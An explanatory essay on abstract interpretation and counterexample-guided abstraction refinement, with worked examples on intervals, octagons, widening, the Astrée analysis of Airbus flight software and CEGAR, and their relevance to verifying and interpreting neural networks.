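# Abstract interpretation and counterexample-guided abstraction refinement as lessons for understanding neural networks

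## Analysing a program on all its inputs at once

Abstract interpretation is a theory for analysing a computer program without running it. Instead of computing with particular numbers, as an ordinary run does, an analyser computes with descriptions such as "x lies between 0 and 10", each of which stands for many numbers, so it covers all runs at once. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed the theory in the 1970s. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, is a related method that starts with a coarse description of a system and adds detail whenever the coarseness causes a false alarm. Engineers first applied both to conventional software and hardware. Cousot reports in *Abstract Interpretation* that Astrée, a commercial analyser based on the theory, can handle more than ten million lines of C or C++, and that thousands of engineers use it. Over roughly the past decade, researchers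 have applied the two methods to neural networks, mostly to prove that a network meets some safety requirement and, more recently, to help explain what a network has learned.

### Why an analyser has to approximate

The usual way to check a program is to run it on some inputs and look at the outputs. In the lecture *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra calculated how long it would take to test even a simple device, the multiplier in his university's computer, on every input. It multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers, so there were 2^54 possible multiplications. At 2^14 multiplications a second, trying them all would take 2^40 seconds, or about 30,000 years. Testing only a sample can miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that tests can reveal errors but can never show that none remain.

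His solution was to study the device's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. Someone who understands that structure can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must too, so reasoning replaces most of the tests.

Rice's theorem (1953) limits how far a computer can automate that reasoning. It says that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial question about input-output behaviour correctly for every program. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) shows why for the question of whether a variable x always holds the same value. Suppose an analyser could answer this for every program, and we gave it one that sets x to 17, simulates another program M, and sets x to 18 if the simulation finishes. Since x stays at 17 exactly when M runs forever, the analyser's answer would reveal whether M halts. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine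 this for every M.

Møller and Schwartzbach also prove that no analyser can decide whether a program may fail, even if it only has to handle programs that halt on every input. Programs without loops can also be hard to analyse. Their example reads three integers and checks whether the cubes add up to 42. Whether it ever outputs "true" was an open problem from 1954 until 2019, when mathematicians found the answer after more than a million hours of computing.

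So an analyser that always finishes must give a wrong answer or no answer on some programs, but its designer can choose which kind of error to allow.

### Erring on the safe side

Suppose a shopper wants to know whether a bill fits a budget without adding up cents. In *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, Caterina Urban uses prices of €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35, which total exactly €14.20. Rounding each price up to the next whole euro gives 3 + 3 + 4 + 6 = €16.

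With a budget of €20, the rounded sum of €16 proves that the bill fits, since the true total cannot exceed the rounded one. With a budget of €15, the rounded sum raises a false alarm, because the bill would in fact fit. With a budget of €14, the alarm is correct, because the bill is too high. We cannot tell from the €16 alone whether an alarm is false. Rounding up to the next half euro instead gives €15, which removes the false alarm but makes the sums slightly harder.

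Rounding to the nearest euro instead would give 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = €14. This is closer to the true total than €16 is, but we would wrongly approve a budget of €14, which the bill exceeds by 20 cents. An estimate that is never too low can support a guarantee that a more accurate estimate can't.

Rounding up is an *over-approximation*. Program analysis over-approximates a set of behaviours. The *concrete semantics* of a program is the set of all behaviours it can show. An analyser usually cannot compute this set, so it computes a simplified description, called an *abstraction*, that covers every real behaviour and possibly some that cannot occur. A pair of functions, one from values to descriptions and one back, defines "covers" precisely. If the larger set contains no bad behaviour, the program has none. A bad behaviour in the larger set may be a real fault, or it may be one that cannot occur,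 in which case the analyser has raised a *false alarm*.

An analysis is *sound* if, whenever it reports that a property holds, the property does hold for every input covered. Cousot summarises this as never omitting a concrete case. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an analyser that answers "maybe" to every question is sound but useless. Møller and Schwartzbach describe the engineering problem as answering "yes" as often as possible within a reasonable time. They note that people who build testing tools use "sound" in the opposite sense, for a tool whose reported errors are all genuine but which may miss some. They also note that designers of analysers for real programming languages often give up some soundness to gain speed and precision.

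Before an analyser can check a property, someone has to write it down. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, define a *specification* as a pair of formulas. The precondition φ picks out a set of inputs, and the postcondition ψ states what the outputs must satisfy. For a photograph that a network correctly classifies as a car, φ might contain every rotation of it by up to d degrees, and ψ might demand the answer "car" for all of them. If f is the function the network computes, the property to prove is

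f(φ) ⊆ ψ,

which means that the outputs for all inputs in φ lie inside the permitted set. A sound verifier computes some larger set A that contains f(φ), and checks whether A lies inside ψ. When it does, the property holds, however crude A was. Choosing φ and ψ well is a difficulty of its own, but once they are fixed the question is exact.

### A neural network as a program

These ideas apply to neural networks because a network, once training has fixed its numbers, is a program of a very plain kind. In a feedforward ReLU network each unit, or *neuron*, takes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU, which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. Urban writes out a toy network that advises an aircraft crew either to land or to go around for another attempt. Its six inputs are quantities such as weight, speed and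 wind, and the whole network fits into fourteen lines of code after the inputs. Three of them, with the numbers rounded, are:

```
x10 = ReLU(0.121*x00 + 0.065*x01 + 0.098*x02 + 2.030*x03 + 0.102*x04 - 2.104*x05 + 1.624)
x20 = ReLU(1.803*x10 + 1.222*x11 + 2.726*x12 - 3.490)
x50 = -2.278*x40 + 0.181*x41 - 16.663*x42 + 2500
```

A single run is easy to follow by hand. If all six inputs are zero, the sums in the first layer are just its constants, 1.624, −0.829 and −0.687. ReLU turns these into 1.624, 0 and 0. The sums in the second layer are then all negative, so its three neurons output zero, as do the three in the third layer. In the fourth layer, one neuron has a positive constant and outputs about 5.025. The network's two outputs are about 2416 and −2416, and the larger one determines the advice.

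Urban's specification for this network requires the first output to exceed the second whenever all six inputs lie between −1 and 1. The run with every input at zero meets this requirement, but it covers only one point in a six-dimensional box. Even on a real machine, which can represent only finitely many numbers, the box contains far more possible inputs than Dijkstra's multiplier has.

The code contains no loops, so the halting problem does not arise, and for ReLU networks questions of this sort are decidable. Each ReLU either passes its sum on or outputs zero. Choosing one of these options for each of the twelve ReLUs in Urban's network reduces the network to a single linear formula, which standard algorithms can check against linear conditions on inputs and outputs. There are at most 2^12 = 4,096 combinations, which a computer can check one by one, but with a thousand ReLUs the bound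 is 2^1000. In practice, algorithms can skip most of the combinations, but the problem is NP-complete, as Singh and colleagues note, and nobody knows an algorithm for such problems whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

A *complete verifier*, given enough time, always proves a true property or finds a real violation. One example is PyRAT, a tool for networks that uses abstract interpretation. Its developers describe it as sound, and as complete for ReLU networks in this sense, in their entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). An *incomplete* verifier may fail to prove something true, but it can still be sound and is often much faster. The theory of abstraction also uses "complete" for something different. In a *complete abstraction*, computing loses no precision beyond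 what is lost in describing the exact result in the abstraction. The full definition needs concepts introduced later.

"Given enough time" is an important condition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the 2026 edition of the annual competition for network verifiers, in which every problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies φ and leads to an output outside ψ. It earns nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, as many as it earns for fifteen correct ones.

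Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem, although Singh and colleagues cite specialised abstractions that scale to networks with up to a million neurons. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies verifiers to small open-weight language models, but treats each layer separately because the tools do not yet scale to a full model.

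Many verification algorithms also implicitly assume exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network computes with rounded ones, and the two can disagree close to the boundary of a property. The competition's organisers tightened their rules in 2026 for this reason. A counterexample now has to satisfy the input conditions exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it keeps its points, but the counterexample does not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict in such borderline cases depends on the software that runs the network. An analysis that is sound for the idealised network may therefore be unsound for the deployed program, although some tools, including PyRAT, account for rounding.

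### Proving a property and understanding a network

Verification checks whether a given property holds. Interpretability research starts without such a property and looks inside a trained network to find out what it computes and how. Its most ambitious branch is *mechanistic interpretability*, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers in this branch often look for a *circuit*, a part of the network's computation graph that they claim produces a given behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the larger aim as reverse-engineering a network into human-understandable components.

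A researcher can reach one of these goals without the other. Singh and colleagues mention a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. It is perfectly robust but has learned nothing. A verifier would correctly certify that small changes to an image never alter its output, but the certificate would not explain why. Conversely, a researcher may have a good account of how a network usually reaches its answers but no proof that it never fails.

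The targets also differ in how precisely they are defined. A specification defines success exactly. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the interpretability community does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Without one, it is hard to say when an explanation is finished, or even when it is wrong.

The verifiers discussed here read every weight in the network, but that does not by itself close this gap. Variables in a program written by a person usually stand for something the programmer can explain. In Urban's network, x03 is a named input, while training determined what x21 computes. Singh and colleagues conclude that a proof of a network's safety may rest on features that make no sense to humans, in which case the proof alone is a weak reason to trust the network. Dijkstra wanted programmers to restrict themselves to programs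 they could understand, so that arguments for correctness would stay short. His remedy is of little help here because nobody writes a trained network line by line with that aim. A trained network is much closer to the arbitrary, given program that he hoped to avoid having to prove anything about.

Still, both aims need abstraction. A verifier needs it because it cannot check the inputs one by one, and an interpretability researcher needs it because the complete description, every weight and every intermediate value, is available but explains nothing to a human reader. Any account short enough to read must leave something out, so, as with the rounded bill, we have to ask which cases it covers and what could go wrong in the ones it treats as the same.

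Abstract interpretation has almost fifty years of theory about questions of this kind. But engineers choose its abstractions to prove particular properties, and an abstraction can do that without matching anything the network has learned. It is therefore unclear how much this theory can help people who want to understand neural networks as well as certify them.

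## Abstraction and concretization functions

Patrick and Radhia Cousot's 1977 theory is based on a pair of functions that translate between values and descriptions. Once a designer chooses the pair, the correct rules for calculating with descriptions follow from it.

Cousot traces the idea back to Brahmagupta, a seventh-century Indian mathematician who wrote down rules for the signs of sums, differences, products and quotients. One rule is that a negative number minus zero is negative. This holds for every negative number, so applying the rule doesn't require knowing which number it is.

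### The best description of a set

Suppose an analyser keeps only the sign of each integer variable. Cousot's version has eight descriptions: <0, =0, >0, ≤0, ≠0, ≥0, ⊤ and ⊥. Here ⊤ ("top") stands for any integer, and ⊥ ("bottom") stands for no integer, which is useful for unreachable code. A family of descriptions like this is an *abstract domain*.

The *concretization function* γ maps each description to its meaning, a set of integers. For example, γ(>0) = {1, 2, 3, …}, γ(⊤) is the set of all integers, and γ(⊥) is the empty set. We say that a is at least as precise as b, written a ⊑ b, when γ(a) ⊆ γ(b). So >0 ⊑ ≥0 ⊑ ⊤. The order is partial because neither of <0 and >0 is at least as precise as the other.

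Conversely, the *abstraction function* α maps a set of numbers to a description. It maps {1, 42} to >0 and {−1, 1} to ≠0. It maps {−1, 0, 1} to ⊤, since no more precise description covers all three numbers.

These two functions form a *Galois connection*, which means that for every set S and every description a,

α(S) ⊑ a exactly when S ⊆ γ(a).

The left side compares two descriptions, the right side compares two sets, and the condition requires each comparison to hold exactly when the other does. If we take a to be α(S), the left side is trivially true, so S ⊆ γ(α(S)). Describing a set and then reading the description back may therefore add members but never loses any. For example, {1, 42} comes back as the set of all positive integers. If a is any description that covers S, meaning that S ⊆ γ(a), the right-to-left half of the condition gives α(S) ⊑ a. Since α(S) also covers S, it is the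 best description of S, in the sense that no other description that covers S is more precise.

Galois connections are named after Évariste Galois, who linked equations to groups of permutations so that he could answer hard questions about the equations by studying the groups.

Not every domain has this property. If we keep only ⊥, ≤0, ≥0 and ⊤, the set {0} fits both ≤0 and ≥0, and neither is better. Similarly, no polygon is the best fit around a disc, because we can always cut off another corner to get a tighter one. An analysis can still be sound in such cases, since γ alone determines what a description covers. *Non-Relational Numerical Abstract Domains* (Miné, 2024) therefore treats α as optional. The analyser Astrée uses Galois connections where it can and γ alone where no best description exists (École Normale Supérieure, *The Astrée Static Analyzer*).

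### Carrying a description through a program step

A program step F, such as an assignment, turns the set of values possible before it into the set possible after it. An *abstract transformer* F# does the same job on descriptions. It is sound if, for every description a,

F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F#(a)).

This holds if running the real step on every value that a stands for gives only values that F#(a) stands for. The rule "≥0 minus ≤0 gives ≥0" meets this condition, because subtracting zero or a negative number from zero or a positive one never gives a negative result. A transformer that always returns ⊤ meets it too, so we also want precision.

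With a Galois connection there is a most precise sound transformer, α∘F∘γ. It expands the description into all its values, runs the real step on them, and takes the best description of the results. It is sound because α never loses a member of the set it describes. No other sound transformer can beat it, since any competitor must also cover F(γ(a)), and α already picks the best description that does. An analyser usually cannot compute this formula directly, because γ(>0) is infinite. Instead, the designer works out the answers in advance and builds them in. For subtraction of signs, part of the resulting table is:

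| First number | minus <0 | minus =0 | minus >0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| <0 | ⊤ | <0 | <0 |
| =0 | >0 | =0 | <0 |
| >0 | >0 | >0 | ⊤ |

The two ⊤ entries are the best possible, but they give no information about the sign. 5 − 3 is positive and 3 − 5 is negative, so the signs of two positive numbers do not determine the sign of their difference. (The signs of two numbers do determine the sign of their product, and a later section returns to such *complete* abstractions.) Under Brahmagupta's rules, which also covered this case, subtracting a smaller positive number from a larger one leaves a positive number. But a domain that describes one variable at a time cannot express that one number is smaller than another.

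To analyse a whole program, the analyser applies one transformer after another. If each is sound, so is the chain, because each step passes on a description that covers every value that can actually occur. A designer can therefore check each kind of instruction once and get a soundness guarantee for every program built from those instructions. However, a chain of best transformers can still give an imprecise result.

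### Intervals and lost relations

The interval domain describes each variable by a lower and an upper bound. Here γ([a, b]) contains all numbers from a to b, and α takes a set to the interval from its smallest to its largest member. The rules for addition and subtraction are

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].

When one interval is subtracted from another, the smallest possible result is the first interval's lower bound minus the second's upper bound, and the largest is the first's upper bound minus the second's lower bound. When two branches of a program meet, the analyser takes the smallest interval that contains both results. If one branch leaves x in [0, 1] and the other in [5, 6], the analyser continues with [0, 6], although no run produces a 3.

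Now consider this program:

```
x = any number from 0 to 10
y = x
z = x - y
```

The analyser computes [0, 10] for x and copies it to y. It then computes [0 − 10, 10 − 0] = [−10, 10] for z, although z is always 0. If the next line divides by z + 5, the analyser raises a false alarm.

Both steps used the best rule available. Copying an interval preserves its bounds, and [−10, 10] is the exact range for the difference between two arbitrary numbers from 0 to 10. But the analyser did not record that x and y are equal. On a graph, the actual pairs (x, y) lie on the diagonal of a square, but a pair of intervals can only describe the whole square, which includes the point x = 0, y = 10.

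When a variable appears more than once in an expression, simplifying the expression first can make interval analysis more precise. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) uses the example X − 0.2X with X in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [−0.2, 1], but simplifying the expression to 0.8X first gives the exact answer, [0, 0.8].

The general fix is a *relational* domain, whose descriptions can link variables. Miné's *The Octagon Abstract Domain* uses constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, where c is a constant. With two variables, such constraints enclose a shape with at most eight sides. After the assignment y = x, the octagon contains x − y ≤ 0 and y − x ≤ 0, which together force z to be 0. The more general polyhedra domain allows any linear inequality over any number of variables.

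| Domain | What it can state | Cost with n variables | Result for z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | x ≥ 0 | grows in line with n | unknown |
| Intervals | 0 ≤ x ≤ 10 | grows in line with n | [−10, 10] |
| Octagons | x − y ≤ 0 | memory n², time n³ | 0 |
| Polyhedra | 2x + 3y − z ≤ 7 | exponential in practice | 0 |

Octagons need n² memory because they hold bounds for every pair of variables. The n³ running time comes from working out what the constraints imply together. For instance, x − y ≤ 3 and y − w ≤ 2 imply x − w ≤ 5. Finding the tightest bound for every pair is a matter of finding the shortest path between every two points in a network, and the standard algorithm for that takes cubic time. For a program with 10,000 variables, that means about 10^12 operations each time the bounds are tightened this way.

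Some properties can't be proved without tracking relations between variables. Miné's example simulates random walks of m steps and counts the end points in an array whose indices run from −m to m. To prove that the program never writes outside the array, the analyser must show −m ≤ a ≤ m for the position a. An interval with fixed numeric bounds can't express this because m is unknown until the program runs, but an octagon can represent both inequalities.

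A reader can also learn something about the program from a relational result. Miné (2017), in *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation*, analyses a function that divides A by B by starting with R = A and subtracting B from R as long as R ≥ B. In the sign domain, R − B is a difference of two non-negative numbers, so the analyser loses all information about R. With polyhedra, it can use the loop test R ≥ B to prove that 0 ≤ R < B at the end. For R to be the remainder, A = B × Q + R must also hold, where Q counts the subtractions. The analysis does not find this equation because it multiplies two variables, which no linear inequality can express.

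### Loops: climbing, widening and narrowing

A loop may execute the same instruction any number of times, and the analyser needs one description that holds on every pass. Take the program

```
i = 0
while i < 100:
    i = i + 1
```

and look at the point just before the test. A real run reaches it with i = 0, then 1, and so on up to 100. An interval X that covers all these visits must contain 0, and it must contain whatever one more pass produces from X. We can write one round of the analysis as

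F#(X) = [0, 0] ⊔ ((X ⊓ (−∞, 99]) + 1).

The symbol ⊓ denotes the overlap of two intervals, and ⊔ denotes the smallest interval that contains both. Here ⊓ applies the test i < 100. Starting from ⊥, the rounds give [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on. The analyser reaches [0, 100] after 101 rounds, by Miné's count, and another round gives [0, 100] again. A value that F# leaves unchanged is a *fixpoint*.

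The analyser can stop at this point. The interval contains the starting value, and every pass that begins inside it ends inside it, so no run can leave. The same argument holds for any X with F#(X) ⊑ X, even if X is not an exact fixpoint.

But taking 101 rounds to analyse a loop of 100 passes is no better than running the program, and some analyses never finish. Miné adds a second counter, B, which the loop also increases by one but never tests. B's interval grows to [0, 101], [0, 102] and so on without end, because the analyser has no bound to apply to it.

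The Cousots' solution is *widening*. The analyser compares the old interval with the new one, keeps each bound that has not moved, and replaces each bound that has moved outwards with infinity. Going from [0, 0] to [0, 1], the upper bound moved, so widening gives [0, ∞). This is a guess, which the analyser then checks with another round:

F#([0, ∞)) = [0, 0] ⊔ ([0, 99] + 1) = [0, 100].

The result lies inside [0, ∞), so that interval is stable and covers every run. Each bound can move to infinity only once, so the iteration has to end.

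The check also produces a tighter interval, [0, 100], which the analyser can safely adopt. Every value of i before the test is either 0 or the result of one pass from an earlier such value. These values all lie in [0, ∞), so they also lie in F#([0, ∞)) = [0, 100]. Replacing the wider interval with this one is called *narrowing*. The usual narrowing operator for intervals replaces only infinite bounds, so narrowing must also terminate. The program leaves the loop when i ≥ 100, and the only value in [0, 100] that meets this condition is 100, so the analyser has proved that i = 100 at the end.

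Narrowing does not help with B. The analyser can only output [0, ∞) for it, although B also ends at 100. An octagon would include the constraint that the two counters are equal, so it would give the right answer.

Narrowing can also fail for a bounded variable. Suppose X starts at 5 and each pass replaces it with 0.9X + 35, a line from one of École Normale Supérieure's example programs. X climbs towards 350 and never exceeds it. After widening, its upper bound is infinite, and 0.9 times infinity plus 35 is still infinite. Blanchet and colleagues therefore move an unstable bound to the next number on a fixed list of thresholds before resorting to infinity. If the list contains 1,000, the analyser tries [5, 1000]. One pass from there gives at most 935, so the interval is stable. The bound is loose but enough to rule out an overflow.

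Widening a more precise interval can give a less precise result. For example, widening [0, 1] with [0, 2] gives [0, ∞), whereas widening the less precise [0, 2] with [0, 2] gives [0, 2]. Cousot therefore warns that switching to a more precise domain does not always make an analysis more precise.

### Astrée and the Airbus programs

A team at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing Astrée in November 2001. It checks C programs for run-time errors, such as division by zero, numerical overflow and access outside an array. Nobody has to specify these errors, because the rules of C already define them.

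Blanchet and colleagues concentrated on a family of programs that control physical systems such as aircraft. These programs run one long loop that reads the sensors, computes, writes the outputs and waits for the next clock tick. False alarms were the main obstacle. The team estimated that if 5% of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines raised false alarms, people would need several years of work to show by hand that no error was possible.

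The team began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. For each kind of alarm, they traced the computation backwards to find where the analysis had lost precision. Sometimes the existing domains could express the missing fact, and a more precise transformer or widening was enough. Otherwise, they designed a new domain.

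One such domain, the clock domain, relates each variable to the number of clock ticks so far, and the user supplies a maximum for that number. The programs count events, and intervals alone cannot rule out overflow in any of the counters. The clock domain can use the facts that a counter goes up at most once per tick and that a flight lasts a limited time.

The team also uses decision trees to handle true-or-false variables. The code often stores the result of a test, say B = (X = 0), and much later divides by X only if B is false. Separate descriptions of B and X would lose the connection between them, so the trees keep one description of X for when B is true and another for when B is false.

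The most specialised domain is for digital filters, which smooth a signal by combining its new value with earlier outputs. Let X and Y be the last two outputs. Each pass computes a new output, aX − bY + t, where t depends on the input, and the old X becomes the new Y. Take a = 1.5, b = 0.7 and t between −1 and 1. If X and Y lie between −M and M, interval arithmetic allows 1.5X − 0.7Y to be as large as 2.2M. The bound more than doubles on every pass, so no finite interval is stable. But consider the quantity

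X² − 1.5XY + 0.7Y².

If t is zero, one pass multiplies this quantity by exactly 0.7. With t between −1 and 1, if the quantity starts below about 37.5, it stays below that bound, which keeps X between roughly −13.8 and 13.8. The points that satisfy such a constraint form an ellipse, and Blanchet and colleagues call the domain *ellipsoid*. Their version also allows for rounding errors.

The team found this constraint by hand. They looked at the code that the other domains gave no information about, recognised it as a filter, and searched for a property that filters preserve. This abstraction was made for a proof, but it corresponds to something a control engineer would recognise in the program because people who understood the code designed it.

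Together with the octagons, these refinements cut the number of alarms on a 132,000-line program from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 on some versions. To limit the computation the octagons require, Astrée relates variables only within small groups. On this program it used 2,600 octagons with about four variables each, and only 400 of them improved the result.

The facts Astrée established about the program's main loop filled a text file of more than 4.5 megabytes. The file contained about 9,600 intervals, 25,400 clock constraints, 38,300 octagon constraints and 1,900 ellipsoid constraints. Blanchet and colleagues suspect some of these are unnecessary but say it is hard to tell which. Each constraint is meaningful, but few people would read the file to learn how the program works.

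École Normale Supérieure reports that in November 2003, Astrée proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 contains no run-time errors. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), the analysis for the larger A380 took 14 hours and raised no false alarms.

In *Astrée*, two Airbus engineers, Delmas and Souyris, describe reducing the number of alarms on a control program of about 200,000 lines. The first analysis raised 467 alarms. Many came from one frequently used operation, which inflated the estimated range of a variable by a factor of 200 or more each time, until an overflow seemed possible. No existing setting could prevent this. Astrée's developers found that the tool was widening too often and added an option to widen less often, which left 327 alarms.

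Many of these alarms came from a function that looks up values in a table and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. Neighbouring entries always differ by more than 1, but Astrée analysed all positions in the table together, so it could not rule out a difference of zero. The engineers added an instruction to analyse each position separately. This removed the alarms in that function and many that depended on them, leaving 11.

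At least one of the 11 alarms was genuine. The program divided by the sum of two hardware inputs after checking that neither was too small, but the hardware could change them between the check and the division. The engineers eventually eliminated the false alarms. In a companion paper, *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Souyris and Delmas caution that a program without run-time errors is not necessarily safe. It could still send the wrong command to a rudder.

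This precision depends on how well the domains match the programs. When Delmas and Souyris tried Astrée on a somewhat different kind of avionics software, which mostly reformats data, one false alarm persisted until the developers improved the way intervals and octagons exchange information. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program may make the analysis too imprecise again, so the supplier must be ready to adapt the tool. Blanchet and colleagues point out that, in theory, a domain that gives full precision exists for any finite collection of programs, but someone still has to find it. Cousot calls the choice of abstractions "completely empirical and experimental", and reports that attempts to have the analyser refine its own abstractions as it runs have not been very successful.

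## Spurious counterexamples and refinement

Astrée's developers had to trace and repair the causes of false alarms by hand. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) automates this kind of repair. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) coined the term and applied the method to hardware designs. Researchers have since adapted it to software, to neural networks and to explanations of what networks do.

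The method grew out of *model checking*, in which a tool checks a property by exploring every state a finite system can reach. A chip with 500 one-bit memory cells has up to 2^500 states, far too many to explore one by one. Engineers therefore had to simplify such designs first, usually by hand.

### Grouping states

The simplified model treats a whole group of states as one state. A group is a starting point if any of its members is, and one group leads to another if any member of the first leads to any member of the second:

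A → B exactly when a → b for some a in A and some b in B.

This is called *existential abstraction* because a single pair (a, b) is enough. The abstract model allows every sequence of groups that a real run passes through, so it is an over-approximation. In terms of a Galois connection, α maps a set of states to the groups it touches, and γ maps a set of groups to all their members. If the abstract model can't reach an error, neither can the real system. Clarke and colleagues also require all states in a group to agree on the facts that appear in the property, so an error state can't share a group with harmless ones.

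The abstract model may allow runs that the system does not. For example, a traffic light might go from red to green to yellow and back to red. If we merge green and yellow into one group, "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself, so the abstract light can stay on "go" forever. This run is a *spurious counterexample* to the property that the light always turns red again, because the real light has no such run.

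### The loop

CEGAR needs an initial grouping of states, which Clarke and colleagues derive from the conditions that appear in the design and in the property. Two states belong to the same group if each condition is either true in both or false in both. For example, if x and y each range over 0, 1 and 2, and the conditions are x = y, x < y and y = 2, the nine combinations fall into five groups.

A model checker then checks whether the property holds in the abstract model. If it does, it also holds in the real system, and the tool stops. Otherwise, the checker outputs an abstract path that violates the property, and the tool replays this path in the real system. The replay begins with the real starting states in the path's first group. It follows every transition out of them, keeps only the states that land in the second group, and continues in the same way. If any states are left at the end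 of the path, the violation is real and the tool reports it. If no states are left at an earlier step, the counterexample is spurious, and the tool splits the last group that the replay reached.

In one of the paper's examples, the numbers 1 to 12 form four groups of three, and the abstract path visits the groups in order. The replay starts with 1, 2 and 3, then reaches 4, 5 and 6, but reaches only 9 in the third group. No transition leads from 9 into the fourth group. The abstract model allowed that step because 7, which is also in the third group, has a transition into the fourth, but the replay never reaches 7.

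Here 9 is a *dead-end* state, because the replay reaches it but can't continue from it to the next group. 7 is a *bad* state, because it leads to the next group but the replay doesn't reach it. The remaining member, 8, is *irrelevant*, because the replay doesn't reach it and it doesn't lead to the next group. The spurious path exists because 9 and 7 share a group, so any split that separates them removes the path, wherever 8 goes.

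Some counterexamples are loops, as in the traffic light example. The replay then has to follow the loop more than once, but only a finite number of times. Once a run has visited a group more times than the group has members, it must have repeated a state, so it can continue forever. The group "go" has two members, and the replay fails at the third visit because yellow leads to red.

The next check takes less computation when there are fewer groups, so we want the split that adds the fewest. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding this coarsest split is NP-hard, although it takes only polynomial time when there are no irrelevant states. The difficulty is related to how they build groups. They partition the values of each cluster of related variables separately, so separating two values in one cluster separates them in every combination with values from the other clusters.

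Suppose a group consists of the four combinations of two bits from different clusters, where (0, 0) is a dead end, (1, 1) is bad, and the other two are irrelevant. Splitting the group into two by the first bit is enough to separate the dead end from the bad state. The paper's fast algorithm treats irrelevant states as if they were bad, so it has to isolate (0, 0) from the other three. To do this, it splits by both bits, which gives four groups.

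On a finite system, the loop always terminates, because a group with one member can't be split. But in the worst case, the tool does a lot of wasted work and ends up checking the original system.

### The first experiments

Clarke and colleagues added CEGAR to a model checker and compared it with an older simplification, which discards only variables that can't influence the property. The largest of their five public benchmarks was a PCI bus design with ten properties to verify. On it, CEGAR took less than a quarter of the older method's running time and reduced the additional memory needed during the check from about 926,000 nodes of the tool's data structure to 350,000. On the waterpress design, the number of nodes fell from about 130,000 to 3,300, but the running time fell by only 38%. The two methods took similar times on the other three designs.

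A harder test was a multimedia processor from Fujitsu. The company's engineers had already reduced its description by hand from 61,500 lines to about 10,600 lines with roughly 500 registers. Two leading model checkers still failed on the reduced version. With CEGAR, the tool abstracted 144 variables, refined the model three times and found a previously unknown bug. This was a clear success for the method, though people had done much of the simplification.

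### A counter that never reaches 51

Three refinements are very few for a design of that size. A much smaller system can need many more if the tool chooses its splits badly. For example, a counter might start at 0 and add 2 at each step, modulo 100, with 51 as the error state. The counter takes only even values, so it is safe.

The coarsest model has two groups, {51} and R, which contains the other 99 numbers. R is the starting group because it contains 0, and it leads to {51} because it contains 49 and 49 + 2 = 51. The model checker therefore reports the path R → {51}. The path is spurious because, in the replay, 0 leads to 2, not 51. The dead-end state is 0, the bad state is 49, and the other 97 members of R are irrelevant.

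Suppose the tool splits off the bad state. A path now leads from the rest of R to {49} and on to {51}, because 47 + 2 = 49. The replay fails again, and the tool splits off 47, then 45, and so on down to 1. Since 99 + 2 is 1 modulo 100, it continues with 99, 97 and the other odd numbers down to 53. Each spurious path is one step longer than the one before. After 49 refinements, every odd number has its own group, and what remains of R contains only the 50 even numbers. No transition leaves that group, so the tool has proved the counter safe, with 51 groups.

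The algorithm of Clarke and colleagues would reach the same result by a different route. Because it keeps irrelevant states together with bad ones, it would split off 0 first. The next path would go from {0} to the rest of R and then to {51}, and the replay would get stuck at 2. The algorithm would then split off 2, then 4, and so on up to 98, for a total of 50 refinements and 52 groups.

If we split R by parity instead, the three groups are {51}, the other odd numbers and the even numbers. Adding 2 modulo 100 to an even number gives an even number, so the even group leads only to itself. It also contains the starting state, so this one refinement proves that the counter can't reach 51.

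The tool could have chosen parity at the start. A two-way split of R removes the first spurious path whenever it separates 0 from 49. The 97 irrelevant numbers can go on either side, so there are 2^97 such splits. Only the split by parity completes the proof at once. The group that contains 0 must also contain every number the counter reaches from 0, which means all the even ones. If it also contained an odd number, the counter could get from that number to 51. Solving the NP-hard problem exactly wouldn't help the tool find parity, because each of the 2^97 splits adds just one group.

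The counterexample shows that the abstraction must distinguish 0 from 49. But the idea that adding 2 preserves parity has to come from elsewhere, such as a designer's list of candidate splits.

*Abstract Counterexample-based Refinement for Powerset Domains* (Manevich, Field and colleagues, 2007) shows the same freedom to choose a refinement in a program that sets x to 0, adds 1 three times and then checks that x < 10. Recording the exact values 0, 1, 2 and 3 removes the spurious counterexample, and so does recording the bounds x < 7, x < 8, x < 9 and x < 10.

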